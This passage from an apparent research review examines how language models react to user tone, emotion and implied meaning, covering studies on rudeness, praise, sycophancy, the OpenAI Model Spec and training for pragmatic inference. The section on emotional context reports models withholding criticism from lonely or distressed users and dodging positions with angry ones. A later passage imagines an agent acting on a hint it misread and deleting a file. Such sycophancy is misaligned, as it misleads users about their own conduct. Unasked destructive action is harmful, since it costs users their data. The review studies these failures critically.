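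Models usually scored slightly lower with very rude wording than with neutral or very polite wording. They scored lower in 27 of 36 comparisons, by at most 3.2 points, and higher in five. Of the 54 comparisons between tones within a subject, only four were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about three, and Cai and colleagues didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

They conclude that the effects largely disappear when they combine subjects, which is true of Gemini but not of Llama. Across philosophy, law and US history, Llama scored 1.9 points lower with very rude wording than with neutral wording. This result is more certain than those for the separate subjects because it is based on more questions. Insulting this model may therefore really lower its score, but only slightly. The drop is far smaller than the 27 points that Llama 2 lost in 2024, though the earlier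 insult was also harsher.

### Open questions in English, Hindi and Spanish

Exam questions leave no room for an answer to be warmer, shorter or less thorough. Mehta and colleagues studied open requests for explanations instead. They wrote 100 prompts in each of five styles for English, Hindi and Spanish, and published them as a collection called PLUM. The English examples all ask about quantum entanglement:

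| Style | Example |
|---|---|
| Positive politeness | Could you please help me understand how quantum entanglement works? |
| Negative politeness | I am sorry to bother you, but could you explain how quantum entanglement works? |
| Blunt | Explain quantum entanglement. |
| Positive impoliteness | Seriously? You don't already know how quantum entanglement works? Explain it. |
| Negative impoliteness | You probably do not even understand quantum entanglement, but explain it anyway. |

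The labels don't always match the theory. Brown and Levinson would class "Could you please" as negative politeness, because it gives the listener room to refuse.

Five models answered every prompt under three conditions: with no earlier conversation, after a polite conversation, and after an impolite one, producing 22,500 responses. A program scored each response from 0 to 1 by averaging eight measures, including readability, grammar, toxicity and how well successive sentences fit together. None of the measures assessed whether the explanation was correct.

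The style of the prompt made a statistically significant difference only in Spanish. There, all five models scored highest with positive impoliteness, averaging 0.068 higher than with positive politeness. Mehta and colleagues attribute this to a Spanish preference for direct, expressive speech. But blunt requests are also direct, and they didn't score significantly higher than polite ones.

In English, blunt requests had the highest average score and positive politeness the lowest, but these differences could be due to chance. The paper's headline claim that politeness improves English responses by up to 11% is based on how the earlier conversation affected Llama 3, the most sensitive model. Llama 3 scored 0.639 after a polite conversation and 0.578 after an impolite one. Across all five models, the difference was a statistically significant 0.030. In Hindi, neither the prompt's style nor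 the earlier conversation had a clear effect.

The scoring may explain part of the English result. One of the eight measures is how closely a response resembles the user's earlier messages. A calm explanation resembles a polite message more than an insulting one, so it can score lower after a rude conversation even if it is just as good. This measure was one of the two that fell most after impolite conversations.

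The scores also shouldn't be compared between languages, because the readability formula and the grammar data behind another measure were designed for English. Hindi and Spanish responses could score lower for that reason alone. Models may have learned each culture's rules of politeness, but these scores and Yin and colleagues' single prompt for each level provide little evidence of it.

### Praise, blame and anger after an answer

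A user's attitude is more informative once the model has given an answer. In *How Human Is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) studied this situation by having participants write their own messages to GPT-4o. The participants asked for a public statement from a company whose toy had made children ill, then asked GPT-4o twice to improve it. Depending on their group, they praised GPT-4o, expressed anger, told it to be ashamed or stayed neutral. Four people who didn't know which group was which rated the improvement from 1 to 5.

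| Tone of the feedback | Average improvement | Compared with neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.84 | |
| Praise | 3.70 | Significantly higher |
| Anger | 3.53 | Significantly higher |
| Blame | 3.32 | Not significantly different |

If GPT-4o used the tone to judge its last answer, it should have changed the statement more after anger or blame than after praise, since praise suggests that the statement is already good. Instead, the statement improved most after praise. The differences between the three emotional groups are small, but they don't suggest that the model took anger as evidence of a worse answer.

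The participants' messages may have differed in content as well as tone. An angry user might write, "This is a disgrace, you haven't even apologized to the parents," which tells the model what to fix. Bernays and colleagues accounted for message length, but not for how specific the criticism was. They also excluded 64 of the 200 participants for not following the instructions, which could have made the groups less comparable.

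In a second task, participants asked GPT-4o whether the company should warn its customers if a warning could eliminate 200 jobs. The paper's abstract and results section give conflicting accounts of how anger and blame affected GPT-4o's advice. The overall differences between the groups also narrowly missed statistical significance, so this task is weak evidence that tone affects moral advice.

The clearest effect of blaming GPT-4o may have been on the users. When participants later wrote to a fictional employee who had made a mistake, those who had blamed the model wrote more hostile emails than those who had praised it.

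### When the user's feelings affect the model's verdict

Emotion could also affect whether a model agrees with the user. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, by Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), tested joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity on GPT-4o mini. Accuracy on factual questions barely changed. With anger, for example, it fell from 93.0% to 92.9%.

Patel and colleagues also asked for feedback on arguments, mathematical solutions and poems, and had the model judge whether its feedback was more positive with or without the emotional text. Feedback given with encouragement was more positive in 61% to 73% of comparisons when a model had written the encouragement, but in only 39% to 53% when people had written it, where 50% means no difference. The result for human-written encouragement contradicts the paper's claim that positive emotions generally increase sycophancy. More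 positive feedback isn't necessarily sycophantic, since a reviewer can be warm about a poem and still point out its faults. GPT-4o mini wrote many of the prompts, gave the feedback and judged it, and the study reports no significance tests.

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) separated warmth from judgment in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*. They took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Seven models first judged each post as a story about somebody else, then received it as a message from the user. In one post, a juror recognizes the defendant as someone he disliked in college, keeps quiet about it and pushes for a conviction. One model called this highly unethical when judging the story but was much milder when replying to the juror.

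The models withheld 28% to 46% of their critical judgments when they replied to the user, even without mention of emotion. Li and colleagues then added a line about how the user had been feeling to the system prompt. Mentioning loneliness raised the rate of withheld criticism by an average of 12.9 points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most affected, with increases of 17 to 25 points depending on the emotion.

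The effect of loneliness is consistent with the model interpreting the user's situation, because people also hesitate to criticize someone who is lonely. But the effect of joy was more than half as large, and a happy user has no obvious need for gentler treatment. The baseline had no added line, so some of the increase may come from adding any personal detail about the user. Testing a neutral line such as "The user has recently moved to a new apartment" would show how much.

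On 400 posts with unpopular opinions, the models seldom switched from disagreeing to agreeing, but they avoided taking a position more often when the user felt bad. With an angry user, GPT-4o switched from disagreeing to taking no position 63 percentage points more often, though it had initially disagreed with only about 38 of the posts. The user in these tests was angry in general, not at the model.

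Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed little when the system prompt described the user's feelings, but it withheld criticism 16 points more often when users mentioned their distress themselves. Someone who says "I've been feeling awful lately" before describing an argument may well be implying that they want gentle treatment, but they probably aren't implying that the model should keep quiet if they were wrong. A model could respond to the hint by giving the same verdict more kindly.

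### Frustration in words and in the voice

Few of these studies check whether the model detected the user's attitude. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) tested this separately from whether the attitude affected the answer. They used eight models that process speech directly instead of reading a transcript. A language model reworded 353 tasks to sound impatient, as if the user doubted that the assistant would answer carefully. The new wording couldn't contain insults, threats, deadlines or new facts, and three people checked it. A text-to-speech program then read the original and reworded tasks, each in a neutral voice and a frustrated one.

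In one test, the models completed the recorded tasks. In another, they had to label the voice in the same recordings as neutral or frustrated, ignoring the words. When only the words were frustrated, the models mislabeled the neutral voice as frustrated in 40% to 75% of recordings, which shows that they had detected the frustration in the words. Yet their accuracy on the tasks changed by no more than 3.9 points, and the style of their responses didn't change.

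Luo and colleagues call this genuine robustness. They are right about mathematics problems, where the user's impatience doesn't affect the answer. But an impatient user may want a shorter reply, and a model that notices the impatience but keeps the same style hasn't acted on that hint. We can't tell from these tasks whether a model would act on it, because most of them had one correct answer and the prompt told the models to answer exactly.

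When the words were neutral, the models labeled the frustrated voice as frustrated in at most 3.1% of recordings. Ten people who heard short excerpts from 50 of the tasks labeled the voice correctly 65% of the time. Seven of the eight models recognized anger in actors' voices in at least 73% of recordings, so they can detect emotion in a voice and missed this one because its frustration was mild. Inside the two open models, a simple classifier could partly distinguish the two voices at the stage where the models process sound, but the difference had faded by the time they answered.

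One model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, scored 7.7 points higher when the voice was frustrated, even though it almost never labeled that voice frustrated. This is consistent with the model responding to a surface cue in the voice without identifying the emotion.

### Is it attitude or wording?

The evidence that models respond to a user's attitude is stronger for judgments about the user than for exam scores. When the same post receives a milder verdict because its author is lonely, the change at least makes sense as a response to loneliness. Exam scores don't change as consistently with the attitude a prompt expresses. Flattery and threats express opposite attitudes, yet both lowered the accuracy of the same two small models, and the effect of rudeness on Flash Lite depended on the set of questions. Sensitivity to wording explains these results more easily than a response to attitude does. Refusals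 after insults could come from either the attitude or the wording.

Nobody in these studies tested whether a model takes rudeness as a hint about what the user needs. An experimenter could do so with a question that has both a short and a long answer:

| What the user writes | If the model reads the attitude | If it reacts to the rude words |
|---|---|---|
| How do I reset this router? | Usual length | Usual length |
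| Oh for God's sake, how do I reset this router? | Shorter | Changed |
| I'm in a bit of a rush, sorry. How do I reset this router? | Shorter | Usual length |
| Oh for God's sake, how do I reset this router? I've got all evening, I just hate this thing. | Usual length | Changed |

The third message conveys the same urgency politely, and the fourth keeps the rude words but cancels the urgency. Human judges would first have to confirm that the second message suggests the user is in a hurry. A shorter reply would show understanding only if it still explained how to reset the router.

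## Can instructions or training make models read prompts better?

If a model doesn't recognize that the user asking "Oh for God's sake, how do I reset this router?" is in a hurry, its developer can write a rule telling it to look for what users mean, or train it to recognize what they mean. Rules are easy to write, but a model may not follow them.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI publishes a description of how it wants its models to behave, called the Model Spec, and released a new version on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI updated it because models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions.

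*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version of the spec with the old one. Models should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction and consider other evidence about what the person wants. If a question is ambiguous, the model should cover all the readings where possible. If it thinks the user might not endorse the request on reflection, it should check.

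OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this replaces the user's judgment with the model's. For example, a model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't act as if the user had already changed their mind.

*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a new subsection of the Model Spec on what models should learn from earlier conversations and memories. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT about her pregnancy in one conversation and in another asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. The model should not mention the pregnancy in the message, even though the pregnancy may explain her request.

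Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue more. He also says the answers to many of the Spec's new examples are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

These are all aims, and OpenAI has said that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests of how well models follow the Spec. The Spec also covers honesty, style and sensitive topics, so a good overall score wouldn't show that a model reads prompts well.

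An earlier result suggests that models' behavior falls short of these aims. OpenAI (2025) had already warned about an assistant that deletes all the files when a user asks it to "clean up my desktop". It told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask questions as appropriate. But GPT-5.4 almost never asked a question when Wen and colleagues removed only the scope from research queries. GPT-5.4 is older than the October version, so newer models may do better.

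A rule about checking also applies only once the model suspects a problem, so it wouldn't help an agent that hasn't read the online shop's payment logs.

### Agents that test instructions against the maxims

*Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) gives agents based on GPT-4 a more specific procedure, a checklist drawn from Grice's maxims. The agents play a grid game in which a person needs keys to unlock the doors in front of a gem.

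| Type of instruction | Maxim it fails | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | None | Get the red key, when there is one | Act |
| Incomplete | Quantity | Pass me the red keys, without a number | Infer the missing detail and act |
| Invalid | Quality | Get the green key, when there isn't one | Offer alternatives |
| Irrelevant | Relation | Can you dance? | Offer alternatives |
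| Ambiguous | Manner | Unlock a red door, when two are identical | Offer alternatives |

Saad and colleagues use the term "Inference norm" for the step from a failed maxim to a response. They tested two versions of the agent on 55 instructions across 25 grids. Both versions received a description of the grid, advice to consider the person's goals, and 14 worked examples. Only one also received the norms, and it had to name any failed maxim before responding.

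| Measure | With norms | Without norms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions | 95.3% | 74.7% |
| Relevance of the response | 96.4% | 76.4% |
| Clarity of the response | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Average length of the response | 228 characters | 401 characters |

In one game, two red doors stood between the person and the gem, and there were three red keys. When the person asked for "the red keys", the agent with norms worked out that the person needed two and fetched the nearest pair, while the other agent fetched one.

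The improvement in correct actions is large and statistically significant, but the maxims may not have caused all of it. The agent with norms had an extra step to think about the instruction, and telling it to "list what you would need to know" might have helped as much. The extra step also probably explains some of the difference in length, because the agent wrote part of its reasoning there instead of in the response. The first author scored all the responses and could easily recognize that a reply came from the agent with norms if it named a maxim.

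The agent with norms classified 52 of the 55 instructions correctly. It misclassified the other three, which were clear, as incomplete. If an agent then adds details to a clear instruction, it may do something the user didn't want.

The checklist also differs from Grice's use of the maxims, because these agents respond to most failures by offering alternatives instead of looking for an implied meaning. A hint such as "I'm stuck at the red door", which contains no instruction, doesn't clearly fit any of their five types. The experiment is therefore better evidence about unclear instructions than about implicatures.

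### Putting a theory in the prompt

A developer could instead explain implicature to the model. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino put a summary of either Grice's theory or relevance theory into the prompt and asked 520 multiple-choice questions about short stories. In one story, Leslie asks Jane about the man she was with last night, and Jane answers, "The latte is unbelievable here."

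The next table compares the summary of Grice's theory with an instruction to think step by step. It shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Lies | Metaphors | Indirect requests | Irony | Failed maxims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +4 | +6 | +5 | +6 | +11 |
| GPT-4o mini | +2 | +4 | +11 | +7 | +15 |
| Phi-4 | +6 | +1 | +8 | +23 | +9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +9 | +8 | +12 | +16 | +10 |
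| Qwen2.5-7B | −6 | −2 | +10 | +11 | +1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4 | 0 | +2 | +19 | +11 |

Every model improved on irony, but the two smallest got worse at explaining lies. In one of the stories about lies, Henry switches off the television, picks up a textbook and tells his mother that he has been reading. Grice's theory assumes that speakers cooperate, which may mislead a small model when the speaker is lying. Thinking step by step also lowered the scores on lies, even without the summary. Qwen2.5-7B scored 82% when it answered immediately, 78% when it thought step by step, and 72% with the summary. Llama's scores were 77%, 70% and 66%.

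The summary of relevance theory usually helped less than the summary of Grice's theory. With it, Llama answered 37% of the questions about failed maxims correctly, compared with 52% when it answered immediately. Sato and colleagues suggest that models do better with Grice's theory because it appears more often in their training data, but they didn't test this.

They also tested whether any impressive-sounding theory would help. Telling GPT-4o to reason in line with graph theory lowered its score from 87.7% to 84.0%. They also made up a theory in which listeners take anything said within 50 centimeters of them as a command. Both real summaries outperformed every irrelevant or invented theory on all six models.

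But when the prompt named a theory without explaining it, GPT-4o scored 90.2% with Grice's theory and 90.0% with the invented one, whose name included the word "pragmatic". The name may do little more than indicate what kind of question to expect.

The full summary did better, at 94.0%, but it also states that a speaker who seems to break a maxim must mean something beyond the literal words. The researchers chose question types that depend on such meanings, so a model that inferred them too often would lose few points. A fairer test would also include remarks meant literally, as Koo and colleagues did by giving each Korean remark two contexts.

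### Training on what the speaker could have said

In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to compare a speaker's words with others the speaker could have used. The Rational Speech Act model makes a similar comparison by calculating probabilities, whereas these models write it out in words.

The model produces its own training material in three stages. These are the numbers for Qwen3-14B:

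1. **Writing questions.** The model thinks of 1,000 topics, such as healthy meals, and writes six questions about implied meaning for each. It then judges whether each question is clear and has a single best answer, and the researchers keep the better half.
2. **Learning from examples.** The model answers these 3,000 questions with instructions to compare what the speaker said with what they could have said. A separate copy of the original model checks the answers. The researchers train the model on 2,759 of the accepted answers but remove the instructions, so that it learns to make the comparison without a reminder.
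3. **Learning from rewards.** The model answers each question eight times. It earns up to one point for the correct format and two points if the checker accepts the answer. Training then makes the better answers more likely.

The last stage compares each answer's reward, R, with the other rewards for the same question:

A = (R − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose all eight answers have the correct format but only two are right. The two right answers earn three points each and the other six earn one each, so the average is 1.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. A is then about +1.7 for the right answers and −0.6 for the wrong ones. If all eight were right, the model would learn nothing from comparing them, so the researchers remove questions this easy before the stage begins.

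To show how much the comparison with alternatives contributes, Park and colleagues trained another version that only received general advice about implied meaning. Here are the results for Qwen3-14B, in percent:

| Test | Before training | General advice | Comparing alternatives | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories, from the same collection that Sato and colleagues used | 81.7 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
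| Indirect yes-or-no answers, from Ruis and colleagues | 82.7 | 84.3 | 86.5 | 86.2 |
| Stand-in expressions, such as "blue jacket" for a sailor | 71.8 | 76.2 | 80.3 | 80.0 |

The average gain was 5.5 points with the comparison and 3.0 without it, so more than half of the improvement came from simply practicing this kind of question. On the short stories, the two versions differ by only about two questions. Park and colleagues repeated the full method three times and found an average improvement each time, but they don't report repeated runs of the version with general advice.

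The method also improved a Gemma model by an average of 5.3 points and gpt-oss-20b by an average of 6.7. It did little harm to the Qwen models' mathematics or general knowledge.

A model that checks answers from a copy of itself can accept wrong ones. When two of the researchers reviewed 100 answers, they agreed with the checker on 80 and rejected about 22% of the answers it had accepted. The training therefore sometimes rewards a wrong interpretation, particularly one that the original model was already likely to accept.

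Park and colleagues tried to prevent the model from reading too much into a remark. The first stage is supposed to remove questions without a well-supported answer, and the second-stage instructions tell the model not to infer more than the context and the speaker's choice of words support. But the rewards depend only on the format and the final answer, so far-fetched reasoning isn't penalized if it leads to the correct answer.

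This protection doesn't seem to have been enough. Among the models' wrong answers to the short stories, those that missed the speaker's intention fell from 40 to 22, and those that stuck to the literal meaning fell from 30 to 15. Unsupported inferences did not decrease, so they make up a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

Uncooperative speakers are another difficulty. Park and colleagues tested the models on courtroom cross-examinations, where a truthful and relevant answer can hurt the witness's own side. The trained models were slightly better at noticing this harm, but the gains were small compared with the variation between runs. Qwen3-8B also became worse at noticing when an answer helped the witness's side.

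### Does a better score change behavior?

In most of these tests, the model explains what somebody in a story meant, but a user who hints at something wants the model to act on the hint. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test instruction following, and Park and colleagues' main tests don't cover it either. Only the agents in the grid game had to decide what to do.

Three of Kwon's six models detected what a user wanted but didn't act on it, and better interpretation won't fix that. Guidance can change behavior, as it did in Hota and Jokinen's study and for the agents told to treat instructions as evidence. But training can teach a narrower lesson than developers intend, which may be why newer models resist a user's preference only when it includes "right?".

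Inferring more from prompts could even increase a model's total number of mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts contain a hint. If training helps a model catch an extra 9% of the hints but makes it see a nonexistent hint in an extra 1% of the other prompts, it will catch nine more hints and misread nine more plain requests. Any more misreadings would raise the total. The mistakes may not be equally serious, either. A user whose hint goes unnoticed can repeat it more directly, but an agent that acts on an imagined hint may delete a file.

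The prompts about the three-page summary would be a good test for Park and colleagues' models. If the trained models shorten the summary more often even in the versions that don't call for it, training has only made them more likely to infer requests.

### Showing the user the model's interpretation

Models will sometimes misread prompts, so another approach is to make the mistakes easier to see. An assistant could show its interpretation above the answer, for example "Shortening the summary to one page", with a button to change it. The agents in the grid game did something similar when they told the person how many keys they would fetch and why.

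The maxims suggest that such a line should include only choices that affect the result, since a list of every assumption would bury the important one. It should also accurately show whether the user stated a choice or the model guessed it, because the user has more reason to check "I'm guessing that one page is enough" than "You asked for one page."

This conflicts somewhat with what OpenAI wants, which Mowshowitz summarizes as models using context silently or naturally where possible. A silent model is more pleasant to use, but users can't correct an interpretation they never see. In the restaurant example, the assistant could tell the user, separately from the draft, that it chose a restaurant with her pregnancy in mind and didn't mention this to her colleagues.

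Showing the user how the model interpreted a prompt works only if the user can recognize when the interpretation is wrong. A shop owner who doesn't know that some timed-out payments went through would see no problem with "I'll charge the timed-out payments again." The model could instead write "Some of these payments went through, so I'll skip them," which gives the owner the missing fact.

Users may also stop reading the line, as they seem to do with permission requests. An experimenter could reuse the faulty recommendations from the study by Zheng and colleagues, show half the participants how the assistant interpreted their requirements, and count how many faults each group accepts.
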